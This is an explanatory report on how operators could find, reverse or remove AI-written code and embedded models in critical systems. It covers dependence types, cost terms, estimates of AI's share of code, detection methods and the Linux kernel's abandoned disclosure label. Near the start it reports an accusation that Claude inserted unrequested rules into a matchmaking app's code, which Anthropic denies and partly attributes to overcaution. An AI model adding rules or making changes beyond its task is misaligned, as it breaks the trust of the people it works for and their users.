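# Reversing AI-written code and removing embedded AI from critical systems

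## What it means to reverse AI-written code

AI-written code is source code that an AI model mainly produced, whether or not a person reviewed or edited it afterwards. Reversing it means undoing what the model contributed. Such code makes up a large and growing share of new software, and many organisations also run AI models inside the systems they rely on. The operator of a power grid or a bank might have to remove some of this code, or a model in daily use, for example because an auditor has found a hidden flaw or the government no longer trusts the supplier. The main questions are what the operator would then have to do, and how much of that work would be just as hard if people had written everything.

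The question is most pressing for critical systems, whose failure endangers lives, essential services, public finances or national security. Engineers who build them tend to prefer older techniques whose weaknesses they know, and many of these systems need a regulator's approval after a change.

A small case from outside critical systems shows what the work involves. In late 2026 Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking app Keeper, said an audit had found unauthorised rules in the company's code. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, he accused Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of adding rules that disregarded users' stated skin-tone preferences. His evidence included a change to the live code that listed Claude as co-author, and a timeline that drew on an engineer's session logs, office chat and the history of proposed changes.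 Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied any sabotage and attributed some of the reported behaviour to "overcaution". Whatever the cause, engineers have to find the rules and work out what they do before they can write, test and deploy a correction.

### How code enters a system

A program is text that a computer translates and runs. A large system consists of thousands of text files, together called its codebase. Programmers keep these files in a version-control system, which stores past versions of each one. A commit is a recorded change that shows which lines someone added or deleted, with a name, a date and usually a short explanation.

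Programmers normally work on a branch, a separate line of development, so that unfinished work does not disturb the main version. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Colleagues comment on the changes line by line, and automated tests run. Once the reviewers approve and the required checks pass, someone merges the changes into the main codebase. Coding agents, AI systems that plan and make changes across a codebase and run the tests themselves, submit their work for review in the same way.

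Reviewers can approve a change that nobody understands. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of software teams in a 2026 TestMu AI survey admitted to merging AI-generated code they did not fully understand. TestMu AI sells testing tools, so it may benefit from this finding. It is also hard to tell how much of the problem is new without the same figure for code that colleagues wrote.

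Code that works today but causes trouble later creates what programmers call technical debt, a term that comes from a comparison the programmer Ward Cunningham drew in 1992. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) defines it as a trade-off between short-term development speed and long-term maintainability. A team that takes a shortcut finishes sooner, but every later change to that part of the system is slower and riskier until somebody cleans it up. A reversal is a very large change, so the team has to deal with much of the debt at once.

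### Three kinds of dependence

What the operator has to do depends on what the system would lose if the model became unavailable tomorrow.

Inherited code is code that a model wrote but that runs without the model, so nothing stops working, at least at first, if the model is switched off. One example is Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, as he recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier. If Anthropic switched Claude off, Bun would keep running as before.

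A system has runtime dependence if it calls a model while it operates and fails or degrades without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends on a model in this way, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude raises the same problem on a far larger scale. Claude Code also contains the Rust version of Bun. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his own installation and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public. Claude Code therefore has both inherited code and runtime dependence, but the two can easily be separated. Anthropic could restore the old Zig version of Bun without changing the model. If the model were removed, Bun would still work but Claude Code would be useless.

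Maintenance dependence means that a system runs without a model, but its maintainers need one to understand or change the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, describe an earlier experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, which found no major difference in comprehension between those of its 21 participants who had AI help and those who did not. But developers whom the researchers called AI-steered did well only with the help, and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had learned to new tasks. A team of such developers could maintain a system for years and discover the problem only when they had to change the code without the model. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' views, raises the concern that developers who no longer understand their systems may come to rely on AI for decisions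 they cannot evaluate.

A project that inherits AI-written code does not necessarily need AI to maintain it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files that coding agents had created in 100 popular open-source projects. Human developers made 83% of the 1,543 later commits to those files. The researchers used the account name on each commit to distinguish people from agents, so they counted a commit as human even if a developer had asked a model for the change and submitted it under their own name. The share of work that people did without AI is probably lower.

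The other two kinds of dependence don't require AI-written code either. A bank has maintenance dependence if its last expert in an old programming language has retired and its remaining staff ask a model what each routine does, even if people wrote every line. An insurer's hand-written program has runtime dependence if it sends each claim to a model for a decision.

### Four forms of reversal

The easiest way to reverse AI-written code, where possible, is to revert it, which means undoing a specific earlier change and restoring the code that preceded it. The revert command in Git, a version-control program, does this by recording new commits that reverse the effect of the old ones. If later work has altered the same lines, the command can stop with a conflict, and a person has to decide what the file should contain. When a model wrote a component from scratch, there is no earlier human version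 to restore.

Replacement means writing new code that does the same job as the old and switching over to it. The translation of Bun was a replacement, but in the opposite direction from reversal, because a model's code replaced code that people had largely written. Sumner chose to keep the same architecture and features and to change the program's behaviour as little as possible. That let him judge the new version by the old one's existing tests.

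Redesign changes the code and also the system's structure, including which parts it has, what each does and how they exchange data. An operator may have to redesign if the structure depends on the model. A bank that built its fraud checks around a model might need written rules, a queue for doubtful payments and staff to review them. The old system is then only a partial guide to what the new one should do, and some of the old tests no longer apply.

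Removal means taking AI-written code or a running model out of a system, whether or not anything replaces it. Leah Rowe runs Libreboot, a free replacement for the built-in software that starts a computer. Her *AI Slop Reduction Policy* describes a feature for ThinkPad laptops that broke their wireless connections until an AI-generated patch fixed the fault. Rowe, who is openly hostile to AI, called the patch "otherwise good" but did not want it. Because the feature would break wireless connections without the patch, she removed the feature too. Users can no longer have the computer set its battery charging limits automatically and have to use a separate tool. This small case involved two of the four forms, because reverting the patch forced Rowe to remove the feature that depended on it.

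### What a reversal costs

Whichever form the operator chooses, the cost has the same five parts:

cost of reversal = locating + understanding + rebuilding + verifying + switching over

A revert makes the rebuilding term small and leaves the others in place. A redesign raises nearly all of them.

Locating means finding every piece that has to come out. It depends on how far the code has spread and on its provenance, the record of who or what wrote it, when, and with which tool. AI can make this harder. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) describes agents that write a new version of logic the codebase already contains, so a programmer who later corrects the original can miss the copy. Provenance records can also be incomplete. Sawada and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's agent Codex out of their study because its commits do not show whether the agent or a developer made them. But a model can also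 search a codebase much faster than a person, and Kozloski says an audit with a Google model exposed the rules at Keeper.

Understanding depends on how much the present staff know about the code and how clear its structure is. The best measurement of this comes from a small study by Oertel and colleagues, in which 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program by hand and another with the help of a chat model. The participants then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both. On average they finished 20% faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Each program was a single routine that its author had produced earlier in the same session, so the result is weak evidence about a system whose authors left ten years ago. In that situation a model may well help, since it can explain unfamiliar code on request. Practitioners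 in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* regard AI as both a cause of lost understanding and a way to restore it, but according to the study, a plausible explanation from a model does not necessarily give a person lasting understanding.

The work of rebuilding depends on how much code there is and how tightly its parts connect, and AI seems likely to reduce this part of a reversal the most. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that a rewrite would have taken a small team of engineers a full year, but with dozens of copies of Claude working in parallel, it took 11 days. The year is his guess, and the 11 days come from an Anthropic employee writing about an Anthropic product, but the gap would still be wide if either figure were far off.

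Verifying means establishing that the new system does what it should. The work required depends on how bad a failure would be and how good the existing tests are. Bun had an advantage because its test suite contains about a million individual checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. Separate copies of Claude also reviewed every line and caught serious memory errors in code that had looked plausible. An operator without such a suite would have to write one first. AI could help with that, but it could also make verifying harder by producing more code than people have time to check.

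Switching over means moving from the old system to the new one while people are using it. The effort this takes depends on how many users and other systems connect to the old one and how long an interruption they can tolerate, and AI seems unlikely to reduce it by much. Claude Code adopted the Rust version of Bun on June 17, about six weeks after the translation began, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". A trial like that is less risky for a developer tool than for a system that settles wages and pensions.

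All the savings above depend on the operator still being allowed to use AI. If the code is being reversed because of a fault in one model, another supplier's model might do the work. If the reason is distrust of AI models in general, rebuilding would go only as fast as human programmers can work. Claude's reviews would also count for little, but tests that people had written beforehand would still be useful.

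### An invented payments system, and a fair comparison

An invented example helps put numbers on these terms. It is a payments system of 10 million lines of code that moves money between a country's banks and must keep working for decades. People wrote some of the code and AI models wrote the rest, in proportions that can vary.

The system is almost 19 times the size of Bun. If effort grew in proportion to length, Sumner's year for a small team would become almost 19 years for the same team, and Claude's 11 days would become nearly seven months. Both figures are probably too low, because larger systems have more connections between their parts. They also leave out recertification, the renewed approval that a regulated system needs after a change. Operators' past costs for replacing comparable systems are a firmer guide.

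Much of this expense would arise without AI. The encyclopedia article *Technical debt* quotes a law stated by the computer scientist Meir Lehman in 1980, that a program under continual change grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that developers have long worked with incomplete knowledge of complex systems, and that software has never required any one person to understand the whole. *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software*, from the University of Texas business school, gives the example of a scheduling system about 20 years old that failed at Southwest Airlines in 2022 and stranded passengers on nearly 17,000 flights. Even Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of programming language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his.

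The right yardstick is therefore a human-written system of the same size, age and purpose. What AI authorship adds to the cost of a reversal is the difference between the two:

added cost = cost of reversing the AI-written system − cost of reversing the human-written one

The difference could be negative, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it is. Edward Anderson, a professor at the Texas school who worked with two colleagues to interview dozens of programmers, argues that AI tends to create more technical debt per line than trained, experienced engineers do, partly because it learns from existing code, including its defects. Sawada and colleagues counted changes instead, and their results were more favorable to AI. In the first month after their creation, AI-generated files received about half as many commits as human-written files from the same projects, and bug fixes made up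 12% of all later commits to them, against 17% for the human-written files. But the researchers suggest that developers may avoid changing AI-generated code because they find it hard to follow. Code left alone for that reason could have as few commits as code that works well, but it would be much harder to remove.

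## How fast the share of AI-written code is rising

The size of a reversal depends on how much of the system a model wrote. Companies and researchers have published figures from 2% to more than 80%, but nearly all of them cover new code, meaning code that developers added in a recent month or year. An operator reversing AI-written code has to deal with all the code in use, and most of the code in an older system was written before AI models could write useful programs. The AI-written share of new code has risen very fast since 2024. The share of code in use lags behind, by an amount that depends on how fast the system grows and how often its engineers rewrite existing code.

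### What companies and developers report

In October 2024 Google said that AI generated 25% of its new code. The company put the share at 50% in autumn 2025 and at 75% in April 2026, so it tripled in about a year and a half. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both companies sell coding models, and a high share helps them advertise. They can log what their own tools produce, which outside researchers cannot do. But outsiders cannot check how either company counts a line that a model suggested and an engineer partly rewrote.

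The AI share of code can rise without people writing any less. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day and keeps doing so after adding an agent that writes 300. The AI share goes from zero to 75%. If this team had to give up the agent, it would still have engineers who write code every day. A team that reached 75% because its engineers had mostly stopped writing code would be in a much worse position.

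Surveys instead ask developers to estimate how much of their code is AI-written. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, got 42% this way. Developers have to answer from memory, and they may disagree about whether a line that a model completed counts. They may also understate their AI use at work because they expect colleagues to judge them for it. Daniotti et al. (2026) raised this last problem in *Science* and avoided it by measuring the code itself.

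### A classifier for Python functions

Daniotti's team trained a classifier to tell whether a person or a model wrote a given function, a block of code that does one job. The team chose functions because they are small and self-contained but substantial enough to analyse.

The team trained the classifier on functions written by humans and by AI. They took human-written Python functions from 2018, before capable models existed, and added some from 2022 and 2024 because programming styles change. They then had one language model describe each function in English, including its input and output types, and a second model write a new function from the description alone. The two functions in each pair did roughly the same job, so the classifier had to tell them apart by how they were written.

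Another model, GraphCodeBERT, turned each function into a list of numbers that reflects its words, its comments and the way data moves through it. The classifier learned to separate the two groups using these numbers. It scored 0.96 on functions it had not seen in training, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

The team then ran it on 5 million functions from 31 million commits made to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024. The commits came from about 100,000 developers in the United States and samples of developers in five other countries. By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of the functions from American developers. The share was 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), estimated the share at 30.1% in the United States, 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China. The American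 estimate changed little between the two versions, although the earlier one drew on a much larger set of 80 million commits.

AI wrote 37% of the code from Americans who had just joined GitHub, compared with 27% from those who had been there longest. If experienced programmers maintain most critical systems, the national average may overstate the share of AI-written code in those systems.

Google's 25% figure dates from the same months as the 29% estimate by Daniotti's team, which notes that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed similar shares. This agreement makes the companies' early statements more believable, but it is much weaker support for their later ones because the team's data end before coding agents came into wide use. The team also looked only at open-source Python, and developers in other languages may use AI more or less.

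### Traces that coding agents leave

Coding agents often leave signs of their work, whereas tools that complete lines in a programmer's editor leave none in the finished file. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues compiled 196 such signs for 63 agents in *Agentic Much?* (2026). They include an agent's name in the co-author line of a commit, a branch name that begins with "copilot", and a file called CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions that Claude reads before it starts work.

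The researchers searched 128,018 open-source projects on GitHub in February 2026 and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted a coding agent. Each project needed at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits, some recent activity and 10 stars, which users give to mark their interest. These rules excluded abandoned projects and probably most beginners' exercises.

This study counts projects, and a project with a single agent-written commit counts the same as one that agents write almost entirely, so the result doesn't show what share of code is AI-written. It may also understate adoption. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that turns off the marks it leaves in commits, and the researchers then count those commits as human. False positives seem to be a smaller problem. The researchers checked about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests by hand and found very few clear mistakes.

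Younger projects were more likely to use agents, but otherwise large and mature projects had adopted them in similar proportions to small ones, which suggests that established software is part of the trend too. Commits written with agents' help were also larger than those people wrote alone, so reverting one would typically mean undoing more changes.

### Pull requests on GitHub

GitHub itself can count activity in private projects as well as public ones. It published its latest figures on October 28, 2026 in its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

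That implies about 18 million in March. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub'ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish report citing The Information, gives over 17 million for that month, up from about 4 million in September 2025.

If the 18 million pull requests from detected agents were 17% of the March total, then people, or agents that GitHub did not detect, opened about 90 million others. The same calculation for September gives up to 165 million. People may therefore have opened more pull requests in September than in March, with the AI share rising because agents' output grew even faster.

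Agent-drafted code differs slightly from AI-written code, because an engineer may have rewritten most of an agent's draft before anyone merged it. A pull request that a person opened may also consist almost entirely of code that a model produced in another window.

Developers merge most of the code that agents submit. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that in February developers merged 83% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. By September the share was 90% for pull requests with agent involvement and still about 86% for the rest. Reviewers may have found the agents' work better, or they may have read it less carefully, and the merge rate doesn't show which. About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed several files, compared with 79% of the others. A change to several files has more places where later work can interfere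 with a revert.

Much of the growth comes from new projects. @IT reports that about 55% of all commits since June went to new repositories, which each hold a project's files and their history. Robbes and colleagues' sample contains none of these repositories because they drew up their list of projects in August 2025. The new repositories also don't include older systems, such as an old payments system.

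The volume is also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. A count that more than doubles in a month is a poor guide to the amount of useful software. EconoTimes notes that GitHub counted activity and did not assess quality. The counts also don't measure how much of the new code reached users.

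Other counts of agents' pull requests are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks only public projects, found an agent's mark on 32.5% of sampled pull requests as of late September. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gives a far smaller number. Its count of agent-linked pull requests rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months, according to ETN's Finnish report *Microsoftin data*.

Microsoft probably looked at only part of the platform. It counted 380 million pushes (uploads of one or more commits) for a whole quarter, but *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports 3.35 billion for September 2026 alone, 4.9 times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 680 million in September 2025.

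### Why the figures do not form one curve

In order of date, the main figures for the share of AI-written code are 25%, 29%, 50%, 22% to 29%, 75%, over 80% and over 40%. They rise and fall because each source counted something different, in a different group of projects, so they don't form a single trend.

Different ways of measuring the share of AI-written code can give very different answers, all of them correct. In a hypothetical project, developers merge 100 pull requests in one month. People wrote 90 of them, at 100 lines each, and an agent wrote the other 10, at 900 lines each. The agent therefore wrote 10% of the pull requests and 50% of the lines (9,000 of 18,000). A researcher who looks for traces of agents would count the project as an adopter, and if every project were like this one, adoption would be 100%. If the developers also asked a chat model for help with half of their own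 pull requests, they might give a pollster a figure well above 50%.

Comparing each series with its own past makes more sense. Google's share tripled in about eighteen months, and GitHub's more than doubled in six months. Part of these increases could come from better detection or from agents marking their work more consistently. But only a very large change in detection could account for increases of this size, and the companies' internal figures also show increases.

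### How much of it reaches critical systems

There is much less evidence for critical systems, but differences between programming languages are an indirect clue. GitHub detected AI involvement in about 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, according to @IT, but in about 21% to 34% of those in Java, C# and C++. TypeScript is used mainly for websites and web services. Banks run a great deal of Java, and C++ is common in machinery and vehicles.

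The gap suggests that AI is less involved in the kind of code that critical systems contain, though even there it affects at least a fifth of changes. Programming language is only a rough guide to whether code belongs to a critical system, since many C++ programs are games and Java also runs shopping apps.

GitHub also sorted a sample of public projects by industry. In health care, mining, agriculture and administrative services, more than 40% of projects mentioned AI, but agents had created fewer than 3% of the pull requests. Agents' share of pull requests was highest in construction, at about 9%, so it cannot have been higher than that in finance and insurance. These shares are not comparable with the 40% figure, which counts projects rather than pull requests. The sample also goes back to projects from 2022, before coding agents existed, and leaves out private code, which presumably includes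 most of the software at hospitals and banks.

*AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) reports that in "critical" open-source projects, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Contributions from people also grew, from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two months in a row from March. AI World says that at this pace agents would write more pull requests than people within a year, but calls this prospect seemingly unrealistic.

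The 10% figure may be too low because AI World searched for agents named as co-authors, and some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, don't list themselves as co-authors in their commits.

The other weakness is the broad use of the word "critical". AI World took its list from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and the list covers a million repositories, which must include a great deal of software whose failure would endanger nobody. It includes software for the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. A fault in Node.js could affect a huge number of other programs, and some critical systems surely depend on it.

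None of these counts separately covers the software that runs aircraft, infusion pumps or bank ledgers. AI's share of new code in these systems is probably well below GitHub's 40%, since they change slowly and many need approval after each change. That share is probably rising too, because AI is writing more of the open-source code they use. The evidence that the share is rising is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

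### From new code to all the code in use

With a perfect measure of how much new code is AI-written, an operator would still have to work out the AI-written share of all the code in use. That share changes more slowly, because new code is only part of the total.

The invented payments system of 10 million lines can show how long the share of AI-written code takes to rise. At the start, people have written every line. Each year the system grows by 10%, and 5% of its existing lines are rewritten. From now on, AI writes 75% of all new and rewritten lines, which is Google's figure for April 2026. The growth and rewriting rates are assumptions, but an operator could work out its own from its version-control history.

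In the first year, the system grows by 1 million lines, and 500,000 existing lines are rewritten. AI writes 75% of these 1.5 million lines, or 1.125 million. The system now has 11 million lines, so AI has written about 10% of it.

In the second year AI writes another 1.24 million lines, but some of the rewriting replaces lines that AI wrote the year before. AI's share of the code rises to 19% that year, then to 27%, 33% and 39% in the next three. After five years AI has written 6.3 million of the 16.1 million lines. People wrote most of the system, although they wrote only a quarter of the new code during those five years.

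A formula gives the result for any year:

AI-written share after t years = a × (1 − ((1 − r) ÷ (1 + g))^t)

Here a is the AI share of new and rewritten lines, r is the fraction of the code that engineers rewrite each year, and g is the code's yearly growth rate. After t years, original lines make up ((1 − r) ÷ (1 + g))^t of the system. That fraction shrinks every year, so the AI-written share approaches a, here 75%, but never exceeds it. With these numbers, the AI-written share passes 50% in the eighth year.

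The rewrite rate makes a large difference. The table keeps growth at 10% and the AI share of new and rewritten lines at 75%.

| Lines rewritten each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 13% | 19% | 24% | 28% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 34% | 41% | 48% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 46% | 54% | 60% |

Growth alone leaves all 10 million original lines in place. Rewriting raises the AI-written share so much because it also removes human-written lines. A model that makes rewriting easy could therefore shorten the delay drastically, as Claude's translation of Bun did.

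The share also depends on which lines the engineers rewrite. The estimate of 39% after five years assumes that they are as likely to rewrite old lines as new ones. If they rewrote only AI-written lines when there were enough of them, the share would be about 27%. If they rewrote only human-written lines, it would be about 43%. Sawada and colleagues found that AI-generated files receive fewer later changes, which suggests a share towards the higher end of this range, but their study covered only the files' early life in popular open-source projects.

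AI can write a large share of a company's new code while its share of the company's total code stays low. At Google, AI's share of new code went from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026. If Google's code grew by 10% a year and 5% of the existing code was changed each year (both rates are invented), the code AI wrote in that period would make up only about a tenth of the total. A startup that began in 2026 would have no old code, so the two shares would be about the same from the first day.

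Many critical systems change very slowly. If the payments system grew by 2% a year and its engineers rewrote another 2% each year, the AI-written share after five years would be 14%, or about 1.5 million lines, which is still almost three times the size of Bun before its translation. At the original rates, the 6.3 million AI-written lines would be nearly 12 times the size of Bun, and each year of delay would have added between 1.1 and 1.4 million lines to reverse.

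## Finding out which code an AI wrote

The first step of a reversal is finding the AI-written code, because an operator can't audit, revert or replace code it hasn't found. Nobody examines a file that the search misses, and engineers may spend weeks rewriting human-written code that it includes by mistake.

The operator's reason for the reversal determines what it has to look for. If it distrusts AI models in general, it needs to know where developers used AI. If one model has a fault, or a customer asks a contractor to certify that it does not use Claude, the operator needs to know which model wrote which code, which is harder to establish. Many coding tools let developers choose between several companies' models, so the name of the tool doesn't identify the model. An engineer may draft a function with one model and repair it with another. Suppliers also release new versions every few months,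 and a fault may affect only one of them.

Tracing the origin of a single line is harder still, because Git's blame command lists only the last commit that changed each line. If an agent re-indents a function that a person wrote, the command lists the agent's commit, and if a person renames a variable in an AI-written line, it lists the person's. An engineer can step back through earlier commits to find where the logic came from, but this is slow in a system with millions of lines.

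### Labels, configuration files and logs

The easiest method is to search the version history for the labels that agents leave, such as co-author lines or, as Robbes and colleagues describe, a line like "Generated by: Claude". This produces a list of commits within minutes. But each label covers a whole commit, so it doesn't show which parts a person wrote. Developers can also turn the labels off, and many teams squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which can remove them. Code that comes from code completion or is pasted from a chat window never gets a label.

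Configuration files show that a team set up an agent, but not what the agent wrote. One such file, AGENTS.md, doesn't even identify the agent, because several agents read it. An operator with hundreds of repositories could use these files to decide which repositories to check first, but would overlook many where agents were used. Robbes and colleagues would have missed nearly half of the projects they identified as adopters if they had searched only for files.

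Logs can fill some of these gaps. An employer or a vendor may record what a coding tool proposed, when, and which model version produced it. The operator can then match the proposed text against its codebase, which makes logs the best hope of finding code that came from completion. Kozloski used an engineer's session logs in this way at Keeper. Matching becomes less reliable as people edit the code, and the logs won't include anything staff did through personal accounts. Logs also contain confidential code, which gives companies a reason to delete them. An operator that no longer trusts the vendor can hardly rely on the vendor's logs alone.

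### Detectors and the base rate

A classifier needs only the code, so an operator can use one where labels and logs are missing. It scores each function, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to flag a function as AI-written.

How far the operator can trust a flag depends heavily on how much of the code AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and the operator runs it on 100,000 functions. AI has written 39% of the code in the invented payments system after five years, and around 5% in the second year of the slow-changing version.

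| | 39% AI-written | 5% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written functions flagged | 35,100 | 4,500 |
| Human-written functions flagged | 6,100 | 9,500 |
| AI-written functions missed | 3,900 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 85% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. But when only 5% of the functions are AI-written, it has 95,000 human-written ones to make mistakes on, and false alarms outnumber correct flags two to one.

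The error rates in this example are invented but realistic. The classifier that Daniotti and colleagues built scored 0.96, which means that when given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the AI-written one higher about 96% of the time. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, that is equivalent to catching 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flagging 10% of human-written ones. The operator could set a stricter threshold so that 85% of flags are correct when 5% of functions are AI-written. The detector would then have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.5% of human-written functions and, on the same assumption, would catch only about 48% of AI-written ones.

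The classifier may well perform worse on current code. Daniotti's team trained and tested it on functions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would recognise code from those newer models. The team also analysed only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, which excludes many mixed cases, such as a human-written function in which an agent fixed two lines. The classifier processes at most 512 tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), so its result for a long function depends only on the opening. It distinguishes AI code from human code but does not identify the model.

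Daniotti's team wanted to estimate AI's overall share of the code, which is easier than identifying individual functions, because a formula can correct the total for the detector's errors:

AI-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 5% example, the detector flags 14% of all functions. The formula gives (14 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), which is 5%. This matches the true share, even though about two thirds of the flags are wrong. A published estimate of AI's share can therefore be accurate even if the detector behind it is unreliable for choosing which functions to remove.

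The correction works only if the error rates hold for the code in question. An operator can check the false-alarm rate by running the detector on its own code from before 2021 and counting every flag as a mistake, since Daniotti and colleagues put AI's share of American developers' functions at zero in 2020.

The date a function was last changed can also narrow the search. A function that nobody has changed since 2020 is almost certainly human-written, so the operator can leave it out. In both versions of the payments system, AI wrote 75% of the new and rewritten code. Only about 52,000 of the 100,000 functions in the first case, and 6,700 in the second, are recent enough to be AI-written. If the operator runs the same detector on those alone, 96% of its flags are correct in both cases, though it still misses a tenth of the AI-written functions. Dates can also be misleading. If a team once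 moved its code to a new repository without the history, every line looks new.

### Watermarks

A supplier could also watermark the code as the model writes it. A model produces one token at a time and often has several plausible choices for the next one. In one common kind of watermark, the supplier uses a secret key to select half of the possible tokens at each step and makes the model more likely to choose from that half. Anyone who has the key can later count the favoured tokens to test whether the model wrote the code.

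In 200 tokens that a person wrote, about 100 would be favoured by chance, give or take 7. If a model chose a favoured token 80% of the time, the count would be about 160, which would almost never happen by chance. But code leaves less freedom than prose, because the language's grammar and existing names determine many of the tokens. If only 40 of the 200 tokens were open to choice, the expected count would fall to 112, and about one in twenty human-written functions would reach that by chance. Ten such functions together would give a clear result, but only if the same model wrote them all.

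Watermarks are attractive because a supplier could use a different key for each model version, so the code itself would show which model wrote it. But only the supplier can add the watermark, and it can't identify code written before the supplier started using it. Renaming variables or restructuring a function weakens the watermark, and having another model rewrite the function would probably erase it. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can also turn the watermark off.

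### Component inventories

Much of the code in a typical system comes from packages that other companies or volunteers maintain. These packages usually have no label showing whether AI wrote them. A software bill of materials is an inventory of these packages. A program creates it by reading the project's build files or the finished software and listing each package's name, version and supplier. If researchers find a flaw in one version of a package, the operator can quickly check whether the system uses that version.

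An inventory shows which packages a system contains but usually not who or what wrote them. The inventory of a product that includes Bun would list Bun under the same name before and after the translation, in which a model rewrote the whole program. Only the version number would change. The operator would have to learn about the translation from another source, and could then use the inventory to find every affected product.

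The two main inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have extensions for describing AI models that are part of a product, including details such as their training data. These can help an operator find where a product depends on AI at runtime. But a model that wrote some of the code and isn't shipped with it is not a component, so it normally isn't listed.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to draw up these inventories. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. The inventory must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the packages that a product uses directly, so manufacturers may leave out the packages that those depend on. The Act doesn't require them to publish the inventory or to record whether a person or a model wrote a component. It generally doesn't cover software that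 a bank writes purely for its own use, because the bank doesn't put it on the market.

### What happened when Linux asked for labels

The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and industrial machines, has tried a disclosure rule on a large scale. After a 2025 maintainers' summit, the kernel developer Sasha Levin drew up rules for AI assistance. Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" line to any patch, or proposed change, that an AI tool had helped them write. The line gave the agent and the model version, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus".

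Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for asking which model was used. The project could identify the commits that might be affected if a court ruling on copyright went against one model, or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove valuable, but an operator might have to make either search in a reversal.

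The kernel project dropped the model's name first. In July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026), another maintainer, complained that the project's history had begun to work like free advertising for AI companies. He proposed writing only "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Theodore Ts'o agreed that developers should be able to leave the name out, because some might be using unreleased products whose names were not public. Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to know only that a model was involved, so that he could review the patch accordingly. A later version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page adopted Brauner's wording.

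Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that maintainers then agreed to drop the rest of the label at their summit on October 8. The news site LWN counted the label on only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, or about 10%. Corbet had counted about 5% in July. One maintainer at the summit guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. That guess is about contributors, not changes, but even if AI had helped with only half of the changes, the label would have identified just about one in five of them.

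Corbet found that many contributors left the label off because they didn't know the rule. Others feared a backlash against people who use AI, according to Linux Stans. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting patches. Vlastimil Babka argued that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors can deny using AI and there is no definite proof, so the rule penalises those who are honest.

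Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the change by arguing that contributors should understand their code, whatever tools they use. That standard is reasonable for reviewing a patch, but it wouldn't help someone find one model's patches years later. The current *AI Coding Assistants* page still requires a person to review AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility, so a search could identify whom to ask. Maintainers also suggested that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. Cover letters normally stay in the mailing-list archive, so a search of the code's history alone could miss them.

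### Projects that ban AI-written code

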